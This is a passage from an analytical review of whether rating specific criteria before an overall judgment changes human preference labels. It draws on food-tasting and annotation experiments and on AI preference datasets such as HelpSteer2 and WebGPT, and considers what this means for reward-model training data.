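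Most of these studies didn't test criteria-first order, so their results are less reassuring about it than they look. They mainly compared an overall-only control, in which people just scored their liking, with overall-first order, in which people scored their liking and then filled in a checklist. In that order, a checklist can affect only the liking scores for later samples. According to the wine article, only one of the nine studies from 2013 varied the order. It used beer, and the order made no difference to liking.

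Expecting questions about a product's attributes does sometimes seem to change how much people say they like it. In *Risk of hedonic bias in sensory co-elicitations*, Jaeger, Jin and colleagues (2020) assigned people to score liking alone, liking followed by a checklist of descriptive words, or liking followed by scales for how well each word applied. Liking scores differed significantly in three of five studies. Changing the words on the checklist also changed liking scores in two of three studies, and scores fell when the words drew attention to particular characteristics of individual samples. The researchers consider scales riskier than checklists, because rating every attribute on a scale makes people analyze the product more closely.

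Evidence on whether just-about-right scales bias liking is mixed. Earlier research suggested that they do, but Galiñanes Plaza and colleagues list studies that found no effect. In one of these, a 2008 experiment, Gacula and colleagues placed a just-about-right scale between two overall ratings.

Jefferies, Bastian and Eggett (2015), in *Questionnaire Design*, compiled results from 11 years of taste panels. For most types of food, people gave lower overall scores if they had already answered all the liking and just-about-right questions about specific attributes. But the panels were not randomly assigned to a question order. If companies tended to put the detailed questions first for products they had doubts about, the scores would have been lower for that reason.

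Some panels also saw a list of all the attributes before they tasted anything. Their overall scores were 0.10 points higher on the nine-point scale, which Jefferies and colleagues consider too small to matter. Answering the questions may affect overall ratings more than knowing what they are, as with the Italian students who rated areas of their lives. That would also fit the 2020 results if people became more critical after answering the attribute questions for the first few samples.

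### When one product loses more than another

Prescott, Lee and Kim proposed in 2011 that attribute questions lower liking by changing how people taste. They argued that liking comes from taking in the flavor as a whole, and that rating separate attributes leads people to analyze its parts. According to Galiñanes Plaza and colleagues, people who rated only their liking for a tea drink gave it higher scores than people who also rated its attributes. Researchers presented a replication, *The effect of attribute questions on hedonic response* (2016), at a European conference, but the conference record does not include the result.

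Galiñanes Plaza and colleagues tried a similar procedure in a university cafeteria near Lyon. They approached customers who had chosen pizza and randomly gave them one of two questionnaires to fill in while they ate. One group rated only how much they liked the pizza, from 0 to 10. The other group gave the same rating and then rated five attributes, including saltiness and cheese flavor. The cafeteria served three versions of a Margherita on different days: homemade, ready-made, and its usual version, with ready-made dough and homemade sauce. A total of 273 people rated a pizza.

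Averaged over the three pizzas, questionnaire length made no significant difference to the scores (p = .66), but its effect depended on the pizza (p = .031). The homemade pizza scored significantly lower on the long questionnaire, falling from about 7.0 to 5.8 after adjustment for time spent in the queue. The scores of the other two didn't change significantly. On the short questionnaire, the homemade pizza came first, although its lead over the usual one was not significant. On the long questionnaire, the usual pizza scored significantly higher than both of the others.

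This is the only taste experiment here that clearly shows extra questions changing which product comes out ahead, so its weaknesses matter. Each group had between 39 and 55 people, and a p-value of .031 is modest evidence for a pattern that nobody had predicted in detail. Each pizza was also tested on a different day, so an effect of the day could be mistaken for an effect of the pizza. People who thought they had queued longer showed a larger drop on the long questionnaire, and queues seemed longest on the day of the ready-made pizza.

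The liking question also came first on both questionnaires. Customers kept the sheet throughout the meal, so they may have read the attribute questions before scoring their liking, or gone back and changed the score. An online form that hides later questions would prevent this for the first item but not for the ones after it.

The same study included bread for comparison, and Galiñanes Plaza and colleagues report that the questionnaire did not affect how much people liked it. However, they give a t-statistic of 1.97 with 176 degrees of freedom and a p-value of .114, when that statistic corresponds to a p-value of about .05. At least one of these numbers is wrong, so the result is not very reliable evidence that extra questions don't change how much people like bread.

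Galiñanes Plaza and colleagues suggest that customers relied more on the attribute questions when they judged an unfamiliar pizza. Customers knew the usual pizza from the cafeteria and the ready-made one from everyday student life. The researchers also note that pizza has parts that people can judge separately, such as the crust and the sauce, and that earlier studies found larger effects for foods people liked a lot. They proposed these explanations after seeing the results, so another experiment would have to test them.

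### Four wine studies

The four wine tastings, held in Toulouse and Bordeaux between October 2023 and February 2024, did vary the question order. In each, about half of the tasters were randomly assigned to score how much they liked a wine and then tick words from a list of nine. The others filled in the checklist first. Each taster saw the words in a random order. This was a sensible precaution because Ares and Jaeger (2013), in *Check-all-that-apply questions*, had found that a word's position on the list affects how often people tick it, and even which samples seem to differ.

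If a checklist is informative, people should tick different words for different wines. The researchers worked out how many tasters it took for this difference to become statistically significant, so a lower number means that the checklist separated the wines better:

| Study | Tasters | Wines | Tasters needed, liking first | Tasters needed, checklist first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 81 | One red with four doses of erythritol, a sweetener | 21 | 15 |
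| November 2023 | 103 | One red with four doses of a stevia sweetener | More than 52 | 40 |
| December 2023 | 101 | Two similar rosé blends, each served twice | Not reached | Not reached |
| February 2024 | 66 | Four whites from different grapes | Not reached | 33 |

The checklist did better when it came first in three of the studies, and the researchers saw a slight advantage in the rosé study too. If order made no difference, all four studies would favor the checklist-first group 1 time in 16. That is suggestive, but the studies weren't fully independent, because 64% of the students in the first three took part in all three. The result also concerns the ticks, which correspond to criterion ratings, not the overall judgment.

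The order did not change average liking in any of the four studies, but the researchers report that liking scores separated the wines better when the checklist came first. In the first study, the scores divided the sweetened reds into three statistically distinct levels with the checklist first but only two with liking first. In the rosé study, liking differed significantly only with the checklist first, and the researchers call that difference marginal. The other two studies had similar results in both orders. Liking did not differ significantly among the reds with stevia, and tasters clearly preferred the Muscat to the Chardonnay.

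A preference that is significant in one order but not in the other does not show that order affects the preference. Suppose tasters prefer one wine to another by 1.0 points with the checklist first and by 0.7 points with liking first, and that each figure has a standard error of 0.45. The first preference is significant (p = .03) and the second isn't (p = .12). To test for an effect of order, we have to compare the two preferences with each other. They differ by 0.3 points, with a standard error of 0.45 × √2, or about 0.64. If order had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur about 64% of the time.

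The appropriate test is for an interaction, meaning whether the differences between wines depend on the order of the questions. The cafeteria researchers ran this test on their pizzas. The wine researchers included both wine and order in an analysis, but report from it only that order made no difference to liking scores. Their evidence is therefore much stronger for the claim that the checklist didn't change average liking than for the claim that it sharpened people's preferences. In the cafeteria, the short questionnaire separated the pizzas slightly better, with differences between pizzas accounting for 7% of the variation in liking, against 5% with the long one, so the two experiments don't show a consistent direction. Whether sharper differences would be an improvement is a separate question.

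### From essays and food to AI responses

The drop for the homemade pizza matters more to a developer who collects pairwise choices than any shift in average scores, because equal shifts to both options cancel out. Suppose people are evenly split between two pizzas, and their scores for the two are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, about the same as in the cafeteria. If extra questions lower one pizza's score by 1.15 points and don't affect the other's, the share of people who prefer it falls from 50% to about 33%. The checklist words that lowered liking for individual samples in 2020 could also change pairwise choices in this way.

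Most attribute questions in taste tests ask for a description, and two people can agree that a wine is sweet while only one of them likes it that way. An accuracy score is already an evaluation, because people want explanations to be accurate. Raters can therefore base an overall judgment directly on their criterion scores, whereas tasters must first decide whether they like the sweetness. Taste tests may thus underestimate how closely raters follow their earlier scores.

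Prescott's explanation may also apply better to some qualities of a response than to others. Judging the parts of a flavor separately could make it less enjoyable, and a joke or story might also become less enjoyable if raters have to score its structure first. This account is less plausible for the factual error in the moon explanation, because raters are more likely to notice that error if they go through the text piece by piece.

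Essay scoring is a closer match because its raters read texts and their criteria are judgments of quality. But the National Writing Project's teachers trained for about six hours before scoring, and practiced again after every major break until their scores agreed. AI raters with less training may have less settled standards, so earlier questions could influence them more easily. The teachers scored conventions almost identically in every group, so developers can expect scores to vary less between forms and groups of raters on criteria with clear rules than on criteria such as voice or tone.

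The biggest gap between these experiments and preference judgments is that no one had to say which of two items was better. The essay graders scored one paper at a time, and the people in the pizza and wine studies one product at a time. A shift in their scores can therefore only suggest how rating criteria first would affect a choice.

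## Evidence from human annotation of text and model outputs

AI developers have collected hundreds of thousands of pairwise choices, which the essay and taste experiments lack. But each dataset is usually collected with a single annotation form, so it can show at most which questions raters had answered before choosing. A few experiments have varied the form, though most of them did not vary whether the criteria came first.

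### What developers asked, and in what order

The WebGPT form made the overall comparison the last of its seven steps and told raters to reach it by "weighing everything up". *WebGPT* explains that the developers worried their detailed criteria might not match those of real users, so they hired new raters and gave them much shorter instructions when comparing the system's answers with answers from Reddit. The shorter form still listed accuracy and coherence before overall usefulness.

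*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that supported its answers with quotations. Raters checked whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it, then chose the answer they preferred or declared a tie. The researchers told them to base this preference on the two checks and some secondary criteria. Only raters whose preferences agreed with the researchers' own at least 85% of the time could supply training data. The checks were therefore meant to influence the preference, and raters who ignored them would probably have failed to qualify.

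The rating guidelines in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) list helpfulness first and explain it as an "overall quality rating". A rater who works down the list therefore gives the first response an overall score before scoring its correctness and other qualities, does the same for the second response, and only then chooses between them.

Other datasets have no single overall judgment, or the order of the ratings is unclear. Raters for BeaverTails, a safety dataset, checked responses against 14 categories of harm and then ranked pairs separately for harmfulness and helpfulness, according to *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024). Four people judged each of MultiPref's 10,461 pairs, and two of the four had a graduate degree in a relevant field. They gave an overall preference and separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, but *ResponseRank* (2025) doesn't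 give the order. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of raters check responses for errors and another give only overall scores.

The table adds four forms from earlier sections. WebGPT, InstructGPT and GopherCite are now historical examples, and the two entries from 2025 are evaluations rather than published preference datasets.

| Dataset or study | What raters did | Order |
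|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (historical) | Judged sources, claims and several qualities, then compared the answers overall | Criteria first, though mostly optional |
| InstructGPT (historical) | Gave each output an overall score and labels, then ranked the outputs | Scores and labels before ranking |
| GopherCite (historical) | Checked plausibility and support, then stated a preference | Criteria first |
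| BeaverTails | Checked for harms, then ranked pairs for harmfulness and helpfulness | No overall judgment |
| Hosking and colleagues | Checked for errors, or gave only an overall score | Separate raters |
| PRISM | Scored whole responses, then rated the qualities of the top one | Overall first |
| HelpSteer2 | Scored each response overall and on criteria, then chose | Overall scores first, choice last |
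| MultiPref | Gave one overall and three specific preferences | Not stated in *ResponseRank* |
| *Command A* (2025) | Scored each response overall, could mark faults, then chose | Overall scores first, choice last |
| *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025) | Judged seven dimensions, then picked a winner | Criteria first |

In every form that has a known question order and ends with an overall choice or ranking, raters could answer specific questions first. Often they also scored each response overall before choosing, and those overall scores are the most likely to carry over into the choice. A rater who has just given A a 4 and B a 3 for overall helpfulness can pick A without thinking about accuracy again.

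### What the HelpSteer2 correlation can show

In HelpSteer2, preferences correlated at .90 with differences in helpfulness scores. Both are overall judgments of the same responses by the same people, so the correlation would probably be high whichever judgment came first. Because no group chose without scoring first, the design can't separate this agreement from any influence of scoring on the preferences.

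The instructions may also have raised the correlation. Raters could use "slightly better" only if the responses didn't differ in correctness or in how well they followed instructions, and they were supposed to prefer the shorter response when all else was equal. Averaging the three most similar answers for each pair also removes noise, which strengthens any correlation.

The 45.5% of pairs that had a consistent winner despite equal helpfulness scores suggest that raters' choices reflect something beyond the scores, though chance would produce some of these winners. Raters could not choose a tie, so three raters who each guessed "slightly better" for one side or the other would all pick the same side a quarter of the time. If five raters guessed this way, at least three would always agree, and keeping the three most similar answers would then produce a consistent preference. Most pairs probably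 had only three raters, so guessing alone would probably produce less than 45.5%, but perhaps not much less.

Conversely, Wang and colleagues found that 7.4% of samples showed no overall preference although the helpfulness scores differed by at least a point. A two-to-one split between slight preferences also rounds to no overall preference, so these samples don't show that individual raters went against their own scores.

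The explanations that raters had to write for each choice may be more revealing. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify what these explanations discussed. Helpfulness came up in 77.5% of them, correctness in 61.4% and coherence in 30.3%. Only 5.9% mentioned stylistic qualities such as being friendly or engaging, and 1.4% mentioned whether a response matched the user's style or views, although earlier research had found that such qualities strongly influence people's judgments.

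The researchers see this as a sign that their guidelines kept raters focused on substance. But raters had just scored both responses for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, so they could have taken their reasons, or at least their vocabulary, from the form. We would expect this result if raters summed up the listed criteria and forgot the rest, but also if they chose the friendlier response and then justified the choice in the form's terms.

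The correlations between scores in HelpSteer2 suggest that a general impression of the response had some influence on the ratings, but a limited one. Helpfulness correlates at .94 with correctness, .50 with coherence and .06 with verbosity. If raters had given every quality the same score as the response overall, coherence should have followed helpfulness more closely, although its average of 3.64 out of 4 left little room for it to vary. The correlation between helpfulness and correctness was .85 in the original HelpSteer. Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness matters more to raters when nearly every response is coherent. The rise could also be due to less noise in the averages, because HelpSteer2 used at least three raters per response and HelpSteer used one.

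### Two labels on five forms

The best experiment on the layout of an annotation form is the one with tweets on one or two screens that Eckman and colleagues and Reiter and colleagues drew on. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, recruited 917 Americans and randomly assigned them to five versions of a task. All of them decided whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. Each version covered the same 3,000 tweets, with three people labeling each tweet:

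| Version of the task | Marked offensive | Marked as hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

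The second and third rows differ only in question order, which hardly mattered. The share of offensive tweets differed by 0.3 percentage points and the share of hate speech by 1.4. Kern and colleagues report a t-statistic of 5.93 for the 1.4-point difference, which is hard to reconcile with the shares. With about 9,000 labels in each version, the statistic would be about 2.1 if all the labels were independent. They aren't, because each person labeled up to 50 tweets and some people label tweets as hate speech much more readily than others. Accounting for this should make the statistic smaller still, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

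Splitting the labels across two screens had a larger effect, raising the share of tweets labeled offensive by about 7 points. The split also changed the response format. On one screen, people ticked whichever labels applied and could stop after one, but on two screens they had to answer each question.

In the last two versions, people went through all their tweets for one label before starting on the other. They used each label less often when it came second, by 4.6 points for offensive language and 1.7 for hate speech. Kern and colleagues suggest that people were getting tired by the second batch, which would make the drop an effect of time on the task more than of the earlier questions. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) found in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* that people's judgments also changed with the order in which they saw the tweets.

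An earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), which Kern and colleagues summarize, found a much larger effect of question order on hate speech judgments. People marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it followed the question about offensive language. They marked slightly fewer tweets as offensive when asked about offensive language first (33.8%) than when asked about it second (35.4%), although Kern and colleagues call this the converse pattern.

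In both experiments, people found more hate speech when they were asked about it first, though the difference was only a fifth as large in the later one. In 2022, people marked 40.0% of tweets as offensive on one screen and fewer on two, but in the later experiment they marked more on two. A developer couldn't have used the first experiment to predict the effect of adding a screen in the second, even though both used the same two labels.

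The hate speech and offensive language labels are closer to two criteria, like accuracy and completeness, and neither is an overall judgment of the tweet. These experiments therefore test whether rating one criterion affects the rating of another, but not whether rating either one affects an overall judgment.

### Effects on the trained models

Kern and colleagues also checked whether the differences affected models trained on the labels. They used the labels from each version to train classifiers based on BERT, an older language model that researchers often adapt for sorting text. They repeated each training run ten times and tested the classifiers on 750 new tweets with labels from all five versions.

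For offensive language, classifiers trained on the one-screen labels did worst. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on offensive and on inoffensive tweets, was 77.2%, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. Their predictions also differed more from those of the other classifiers. However, accuracy was measured against labels that mostly came from two-screen versions, as there was no independent standard for whether a tweet was offensive.

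The two versions that differed only in question order produced similar classifiers. For hate speech, balanced accuracy was 70.4% when people had labeled hate speech first and 68.1% when they had labeled it second. Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold a classifier uses to separate hateful from harmless tweets. The area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on that threshold, is the chance that the classifier scores a random hateful tweet above a random harmless one. It was .803 and .800, respectively. Question order may have shifted the threshold slightly, but it made almost no difference to how the classifiers ranked tweets. Ranking is the closer analogy to a reward model, which has to give the better of two responses a higher score.

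Classifiers trained on one version of the task also did no better on that version's labels than on labels from the others. If one form had led people to follow a simple rule, a classifier should have predicted that form's labels especially well. The forms seem to have changed how readily people applied a label more than what they based it on. This result may not carry over to a form with several criteria and a final choice, which gives raters more opportunity to follow a rule.

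### Checking for errors before giving a score

Hosking and colleagues came closer to testing criteria-first order on AI responses. Crowdworkers saw a prompt with two responses, usually from different chatbots. One group checked each response for up to ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, irrelevant material and refusing a reasonable request, and then scored its overall quality from 1 to 5. The other group gave only the overall score and never saw the list of errors. The researchers prevented people from joining both groups, but they don't say that they assigned people at random, and they paid the error-checking group twice as much per pair.

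Almost every type of error correlated more strongly with the overall scores of people who had checked for errors than with the control group's scores. Hosking and colleagues conclude that checking for errors primed the overall judgment, which would be an assimilation effect. But the comparison is flawed because the first group's scores were compared with errors the same people had marked, while the control group marked no errors, so the researchers had to compare its scores with errors marked by someone else.

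Two judgments by the same people usually agree better than two judgments by different people, even if neither judgment influences the other. Suppose the true quality of the responses has a variance of 1, each group's shared impression of a response adds 0.25, and each question adds another 0.25 of noise. Error marks and overall scores then correlate at 1.25/1.5 = .83 within one group and 1/1.5 = .67 between groups, even though question order has no effect. Comparing both sets of scores with errors marked by a third group would have avoided this problem.

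The instructions also differed. Both groups could use any criteria they thought important, but the first group had to mention in a text box any that weren't on the list. That small extra effort may have encouraged them to rely on the listed errors.

Average scores don't have the problem of shared raters, and they show no consistent shift. The second experiment used seven kinds of error and a new set of responses:

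| Source of the responses | First experiment, overall only | First experiment, errors first | Second experiment, overall only | Second experiment, errors first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command 52B | 3.59 | 3.51 | 3.72 | 3.75 |
| Command 6B | 3.49 | 3.52 | 3.51 | 3.57 |
| Falcon 40B | 3.79 | 3.66 | 3.51 | 3.53 |
| MPT 30B | 3.76 | 3.77 | 3.39 | 3.50 |
| Llama 2 13B | | | 3.52 | 3.63 |
| Reference texts | 3.62 | 3.50 | | |

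On average, scores were 0.06 points lower after the error check in the first experiment and 0.07 points higher in the second. The ranking changed in the first experiment. The control group ranked Falcon first and the reference texts (existing summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides) third, while the group that had checked for errors ranked MPT first and the reference texts last. Hosking and colleagues report that the reference texts got the lowest quality scores, but this is true only of the error-checking group's scores.

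The differences are small enough to be chance, so they don't establish that criterion questions change which system wins. They also don't closely match the error counts. If the check had lowered scores by making errors more prominent, the systems with the most errors should have lost the most. Command 6B had the most marked errors, but its score rose slightly. In the second experiment, the two groups ranked the chatbots in the same order, apart from a tie.

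### What the error checkers missed

A criterion question can correct an overall judgment only if raters answer it well, and the second experiment gives reason to doubt that they do. Hosking and colleagues gave the chatbots hidden instructions to sound confident or cautious, and then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The error form told crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. These are the shares of responses in which each side found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

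| Tone of the response | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found more errors as the responses became more confident, while the crowdworkers found fewer. The researchers knew their own hypothesis and checked only a subset of the responses, so the exact gaps are uncertain. But crowdworkers seem to have missed most of the factual errors even though the form asked about them directly. If a rater in the moon task misses B's mistake and gives B a 5 for accuracy, asking about accuracy first could help B.

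General impressions also influenced the error marks. As an attention check, some pairs included a response that the same chatbot had written for a different prompt. Such a response is irrelevant, but it should be as factual and self-consistent as any other. People still marked it down on both criteria, and this halo effect arose before they had given any overall score.

### Personal experience and harm ratings

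In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) varied what people thought about before labeling, without asking them about any criteria. They had 104 people rate the harmfulness of ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender from 1 to 5. First, 60 of them read a short story about a related dispute and answered roughly five questions from a chatbot about their own experiences. A language model turned their answers into a first-person narrative, which they could reread while labeling. The other 44 rated the posts without this preparation.

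The average harm rating was 3.12 after the interview and 2.78 without it (p = .029). The share of "clearly harmful" ratings rose from 9.5% to 17.3%, and 25 of the 30 posts received higher average ratings. The increase was larger among people not recruited for relevant personal experience. This fits the idea that people judge by what comes easily to mind, since those with direct experience would have been more likely to think of it even without the interview.

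Munir and colleagues acknowledge that people may have guessed what the study was about and rated the posts as more harmful for that reason. They counter that people agreed with each other less after the interview, whereas a push toward one expected answer should make them agree more. That argument is not very strong, because a hint that some people take and others ignore also reduces agreement.

The study tested the interview, the narrative and the extra time together, so we can't tell which of them mattered. The interview group also described their connection to the topic before labeling, while the control group did so afterwards. The result is further evidence that earlier questions can shift an average rating, though such a shift could cancel out in a comparison. The researchers also picked posts that people with different backgrounds would read differently, and they expect smaller effects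 on ordinary material.

### How close this comes to a direct test

A direct test would randomly assign raters to a criteria-first form or an overall-only form and have them choose between the same pairs of AI responses. None of these experiments did that. The tweet experiments varied the order and layout of two specific labels, and Munir and colleagues varied whether people reflected on their own lives. Bansal and colleagues, who found that scores and comparisons often disagreed, varied the format of an overall judgment without asking about criteria, as did *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*.

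Hosking and colleagues had almost the right groups for this comparison but recorded scores instead of choices. Raters saw two responses at a time, so the higher score suggests which one they would have picked. The researchers have released their data, so it may be possible to compare these implied choices between the groups. However, many pairs would tie on a five-point scale, and without random assignment, a difference could come from the raters rather than the form.

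WebGPT's data may come closer to an experiment on actual choices because, for most of the project, raters had to complete the steps before the final rating in only 10% of comparisons. If the software picked that 10% at random and the records show which comparisons they were, researchers could compare the final ratings in the two sets, for example by how often raters chose the longer answer. With about 2,000 comparisons in one set and 18,000 in the other, a difference of three or four percentage points would probably be detectable.

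Such a difference would understate the effect of the criterion questions. If raters answered them in half of the optional cases, the measured difference would be about half as large as the difference between always and never answering. The same raters also worked on both sets and knew the criteria from their instructions, so they may have had accuracy and coherence in mind even when they skipped the questions.

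## Whether criteria distort or improve the overall judgment

Even a perfect experiment on criteria-first order could show only that raters' choices had changed. Suppose a rater in the moon task picks the warmer response B on an overall-only form, but picks A after scoring accuracy and finding the error about the Earth's shadow. Calling this switch a bias or an improvement requires a standard for what makes a choice correct.

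### Three standards for a correct choice

One possible standard is the unprompted verdict, the choice raters make when nobody asks them about criteria. An overall-only control measures it directly, and it resembles the way most people judge a chatbot. By this standard, the rater should have stayed with B. But this standard also counts oversights as preferences, since a rater who missed the error about the moon never weighed it against the friendly tone.

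The reflective verdict is the choice raters would stand by after reading both responses carefully, learning the relevant facts and thinking about what matters to them. Here that is probably A, although someone could still decide on reflection that a child learns more from playing with a lamp and a ball. This verdict is hard to measure because any procedure that gets people to reflect has to ask them questions, which could sway them just as criterion questions do.

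Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, came fairly close to measuring this. Twenty people chose between 600 pairs of AI-generated app screens, and 13 of them later revisited the 106 pairs on which the group had split almost evenly. They saw their earlier choice, wrote a short reason for it and could change it. They kept 92.7% of their choices, which suggests that reflection seldom changes an unprompted choice, even on contested pairs. But people who see their earlier choice and have to explain it may simply defend it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where people couldn't see their earlier answers, only 68% of choices stayed the same. App screens also contain nothing like a false claim about the moon, which careful rereading could uncover.

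An external standard is any measure other than the rater's own verdict, such as a fact check, expert opinion or people's satisfaction weeks later. A fact check favors A, but a test of which explanation children enjoy more might favor B. The standard researchers choose can therefore determine whether the criteria seem to help.

### Whether raters have a preference to distort

The unprompted judgment is a natural baseline if raters already prefer one response before anyone asks them. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in a 1995 article, "The Construction of Preference", that people often have no such preference. In Ghafouri and colleagues' summary of the argument, people don't have complete rankings of their options for a researcher to reveal, so they form a preference when they have to answer.

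Some of the best evidence comes from preference reversals, which Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reported in 1971. People considered two gambles, one with a good chance of a small win and the other with a small chance of a large win. Many chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. If they had a single stable ranking, they would have chosen the gamble they priced higher.

If Slovic is right, raters who use an overall-only form also build a preference, perhaps from whatever stands out on a quick reading, such as length or warmth, so that form isn't neutral either. Criterion questions change what stands out, but they don't necessarily replace a real preference with an artificial one.

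Some answers still tell a developer more than others. Ghafouri and colleagues divide them into four types, and illustrate these with 44 cases from PRISM in which someone scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on different occasions:

| Type of answer | What lies behind it | Example | Share of the 44 cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no view but has to answer | A stock greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 | 57% | Leave out or give less weight |
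| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view from whatever stands out | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 32% | Improve the questions and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The task confused the rater, or the rater read carelessly | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 9% | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, though perhaps not a settled one | A response agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person scored 63 and 85 | 2% | Use for training |

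The researchers looked only at inconsistent answers, so the 2% doesn't mean that genuine preferences are rare in PRISM. They also had to use judgment to separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences. They classified an answer as a non-attitude if the content gave people no plausible basis for a preference, and as a constructed preference if people could reasonably judge the content in several ways.

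Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistency affects the pooled result, using PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. When they left out the less consistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistency was not just random noise, since the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale.

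This result concerns inconsistency between similar prompts, not question order, and it doesn't show that the consistent raters were right. Someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 can hardly be inconsistent by this measure, which could explain part of the gap. The result does show that deciding which answers to count as real preferences can change many labels.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose that a genuine preference should stay stable over time and across wordings, predict behavior, and fit the person's related attitudes. By these tests, a choice that flips when the criterion questions come first looks like a constructed preference. But a rater who always adds up the same four scores would also choose consistently from week to week, so a developer who repeats a single rating form can't tell whether the stability comes from the rater or the form.

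### The argument that the change is a bias

The case against criteria-first order has four premises:

1. Without criterion questions, raters would already prefer one of the responses.
2. The reward model should learn that preference.
3. Rating criteria first changes some choices.
4. The form causes these changes, not anything in the responses that raters care about.

If all four are true, the changed choices are errors, and errors that lean in one direction are a bias.

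Slovic's work challenges the claim that raters already have a preference. Defenders of the argument can reply that people still choose predictably under given conditions, and that a reward model should learn how they choose when they use a chatbot. This reply is more plausible, but it weakens the case for using an overall-only form as the baseline, because chatbot users are seldom paid to compare two responses side by side. Whether the reward model should learn such choices at all depends on its purpose. Criteria probably change choices between pairs of AI responses, but this has not been tested.

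The fourth premise faces the most serious objection. In the moon task, the error is in response B whether or not the form mentions accuracy. If scoring accuracy leads a rater to find it, the choice changes because of something in the response that the rater cares about. The premise does hold when a rater picks B only because it has the higher total, since that rater is following the developer's choice of criteria. The argument therefore applies to only some of the ways criteria can change a choice.

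### The argument that the change is a correction

The case in favor also has four premises:

1. Raters care about accuracy, even when it isn't on their minds.
2. When a form asks only which response is better, they sometimes overlook it.
3. Scoring accuracy makes them notice what they had overlooked.
4. They then give accuracy about as much weight as they would after reflection.

If so, criteria-first choices should be closer to the reflective verdict than unprompted ones are.

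Nearly everyone wants explanations to be accurate, so the first premise is safe to assume for accuracy. It is less safe for complexity or verbosity, which raters may not care about until a developer puts them on a form. Criteria can also determine how raters interpret the overall question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. A list of criteria could bring these interpretations closer together, but by imposing the developer's own.

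Hosking and colleagues found that raters don't always notice errors, even when a form asks about them. But the main difficulty is how much weight raters give to what they find, because scoring accuracy first could take them from neglecting it to overrating it. In the earlier invented pair, 27% of raters chose A, the more accurate response, on the overall-only form, where accuracy had a weight of 0.4. On the criteria-first form, where the weight was 0.7, 62% did. Suppose that the raters would settle on 0.5 after reflection, so that 38% would choose A. Scoring accuracy first would then move them in the right direction but too far, leaving the criteria-first form off by 24 percentage points, compared with 11 for the overall-only form.

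### When analyzing a choice makes it worse

Experiments in which people explain their preferences suggest that they can give criteria the wrong weights. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 students' ratings of five strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Half of the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about their choice of university major. The ratings of the students who wrote about the jams correlated with the experts' at .11, compared with .55 for the other students, according to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*.

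Wilson and Schooler's second study, in which 243 students chose college courses, is closer to a rating form. Some students analyzed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than the control group's. Thorsteinson and Withrow (2009), in *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?*, note that evaluating everything was more harmful than giving reasons. They describe that task as rating how much each piece of information influenced the decision, which differs slightly from scoring a course on its workload or teaching.

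Wilson and Schooler explain the two effects differently. Giving reasons may lead people to base their choice on the wrong criteria, while evaluating many attributes makes their judgments more moderate, so the options seem more alike. The Italian students showed a similar effect after scoring areas of their lives. If scoring criteria reduced the perceived difference between two responses from 1 to 0.5, the share of raters who pick the better one would fall from 73% to 62%.

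The jam result may not apply directly to AI raters. Most of the students tasted all five jams before writing about any of them, so they had to rely on memory, whereas raters can reread both responses. Five early participants wrote about each jam right after tasting it and agreed with the experts more closely, though five people is too small a sample to show much. The MIT Press Reader also suggests that students may have matched their ratings to their reasons in order to look consistent. That would weaken the claim that introspection misleads people, but critics of criteria-first forms worry that raters will do the same thing.

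The choice of standard matters here too. The "experts" on the courses were students who had evaluated them, and someone who likes a jam that experts dislike hasn't made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) conceded this in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* and used people's own later satisfaction instead. They had 43 women rate five posters and take one home. Of the 21 in the control group, 20 chose a Monet or a Van Gogh. Of the 22 who had first written down what they liked and disliked about each poster, 14 chose a Monet or a Van Gogh and eight chose a humorous poster, such as one of a cat on a rope. About three weeks later, the women who had given reasons were roughly half a standard deviation less satisfied with their posters than the control group (p = .02).

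Wilson and colleagues argue that writing down reasons changed the women's preferences, which later drifted back. However, among women who chose a painting, those who had given reasons were also less satisfied than controls. These subgroups are small and self-selected, but the pattern suggests that choosing a different kind of poster doesn't fully explain the lower satisfaction.

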